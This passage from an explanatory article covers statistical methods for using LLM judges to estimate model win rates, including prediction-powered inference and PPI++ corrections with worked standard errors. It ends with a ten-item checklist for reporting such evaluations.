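Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Success depended heavily on the task. On a dataset about persuasion, human raters had an alpha of 0.31, and adding any of the tested models lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18, so none passed. On moral judgments, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45.

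The test is less useful when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Some questions of taste won't reach that threshold, even where the win rate is clear.

An LLM judge can also pass and still get the win rate wrong. Suppose a human rater and the LLM each disagree with the majority on 10% of questions. The human's disagreements go both ways and cancel out, while the LLM's always favour the model under test. The LLM could pass because it agrees with the other raters as often as the human does, but it would overestimate the model's win rate by 10 points.

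### Correcting the win rate

If the judge's bias is measurable, the evaluator can subtract it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. Applied to a win rate, the method is

corrected win rate = judge's average on all questions − (judge's average − people's average on the rated questions)

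Suppose the evaluator has collected 5,000 questions from the forum, and the judge gives the model a win rate of 62% on them. People have also rated a random 300 of these questions, and the win rate from their ratings is 7 points lower than the judge's on the same 300, so the corrected win rate is 55%.

The standard error has to cover both samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

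√[p × (1 − p) / N + (d − b²) / n]

where p is the judge's average, N the number of judge verdicts, n the number of human ratings, d the share of rated questions on which judge and human disagree, and b the bias. If they agree 75% of the time, d is 0.25 and the standard error is

√[0.62 × 0.38 / 5,000 + (0.25 − 0.07²) / 300] ≈ 0.029

The 300 human ratings on their own have the same standard error, √(0.55 × 0.45 / 300), or 0.029, so adding the 5,000 verdicts did not make the estimate more precise. When the judge disagrees with people this often, estimating its bias is about as hard as estimating the win rate directly.

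Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

corrected win rate = people's average + λ × (judge's average on all questions − judge's average on the rated ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends mostly on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here the correlation is 0.49 and the best λ is about 0.48. The tuned method's standard error is 0.025, and the evaluator would otherwise need about 390 human ratings to get one that low.

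| Method | Win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 verdicts | 62% | 0.007 | 60.7% to 63.3% |
| People alone, 300 ratings | 55% | 0.029 | 49.4% to 60.6% |
| Plain correction | 55% | 0.029 | 49.2% to 60.8% |
| Tuned correction | 55% | 0.025 | 50.1% to 59.9% |

The judge's own interval is by far the narrowest, but it misses the people's average by more than five points. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) examined the general problem and found that prediction-powered inference gave valid intervals, while treating predictions as real data generally didn't.

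In this example, the judge saves about 90 human ratings, or $90 at a dollar each, and its 5,000 comparisons would cost between $5 and $75 at the prices quoted earlier. With 85% agreement, the 300 human ratings would be as informative as about 560 ratings without the judge, but with 65% agreement they would be equivalent to only about 325. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes the human sample about one and a half times as effective and would take about 82% agreement here. An evaluator whose judge falls well short of that should probably buy more human ratings instead.

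The correction works only if the rated questions are a random sample of all the questions. If people rate only the short answers because those are quicker to read, and the judge overrates long ones, the correction will be too small. Each model also needs its own ratings, since a judge that overrates one model by 7 points may not overrate another by the same amount.

The method corrects the judge towards the preferences of whoever supplied the ratings. If the 300 ratings come from crowdworkers, 55% is an estimate of what crowdworkers prefer. The ratings should come from forum members if possible, and the standard errors should account for members who give several ratings. The evaluator also has to decide how to divide the ratings among questions, because the correction is most precise with one rating on each of 300 questions, while the replacement test needs three ratings on each of 100.

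### What to report

Bean and colleagues end with a checklist for people who build benchmarks, and suggest publishing the answers with an explanation for every item skipped. A version for estimated votes would include the following:

1. Name the community, the dates of the questions, and the kind of human answer that served as the baseline. State whether the estimate is for labelled or unlabelled answers.
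2. Describe the proxy in enough detail for someone to repeat the work. For a model, give the exact version, settings and prompt. For people, explain how you recruited them, what you asked, and how many are members of the forum.
3. Say which human judgments you checked the proxy against, and what they leave untested. "We checked the judge on archived human comments only" tells readers a lot.
4. Give the win rate before and after correction, with a 95% interval for each, the share of ties, and the number of separate questions and raters.
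5. Report agreement on single answers as a plain percentage and corrected for chance, beside the agreement between people on the same answers.
6. If you rank models, report agreement on the ranking separately, with the number of models and the gaps between them. Nine models that differ widely are easier to rank than nine close ones.
7. Show how the win rate changes when you swap the order of the answers, remove the formatting, or look only at answers of similar length.
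8. Read at least 50 cases in which the proxy and people disagreed, and describe any pattern. If most involve jokes or personal stories, readers can judge for themselves how much that matters on their forum.
9. List every judge, prompt and filter you tried, including those you dropped, and say which choices you made after seeing results. Han and Kim did this when they dropped a sixth judge partway through their study.
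10. Say whether the proxy's training data could include the threads you used.
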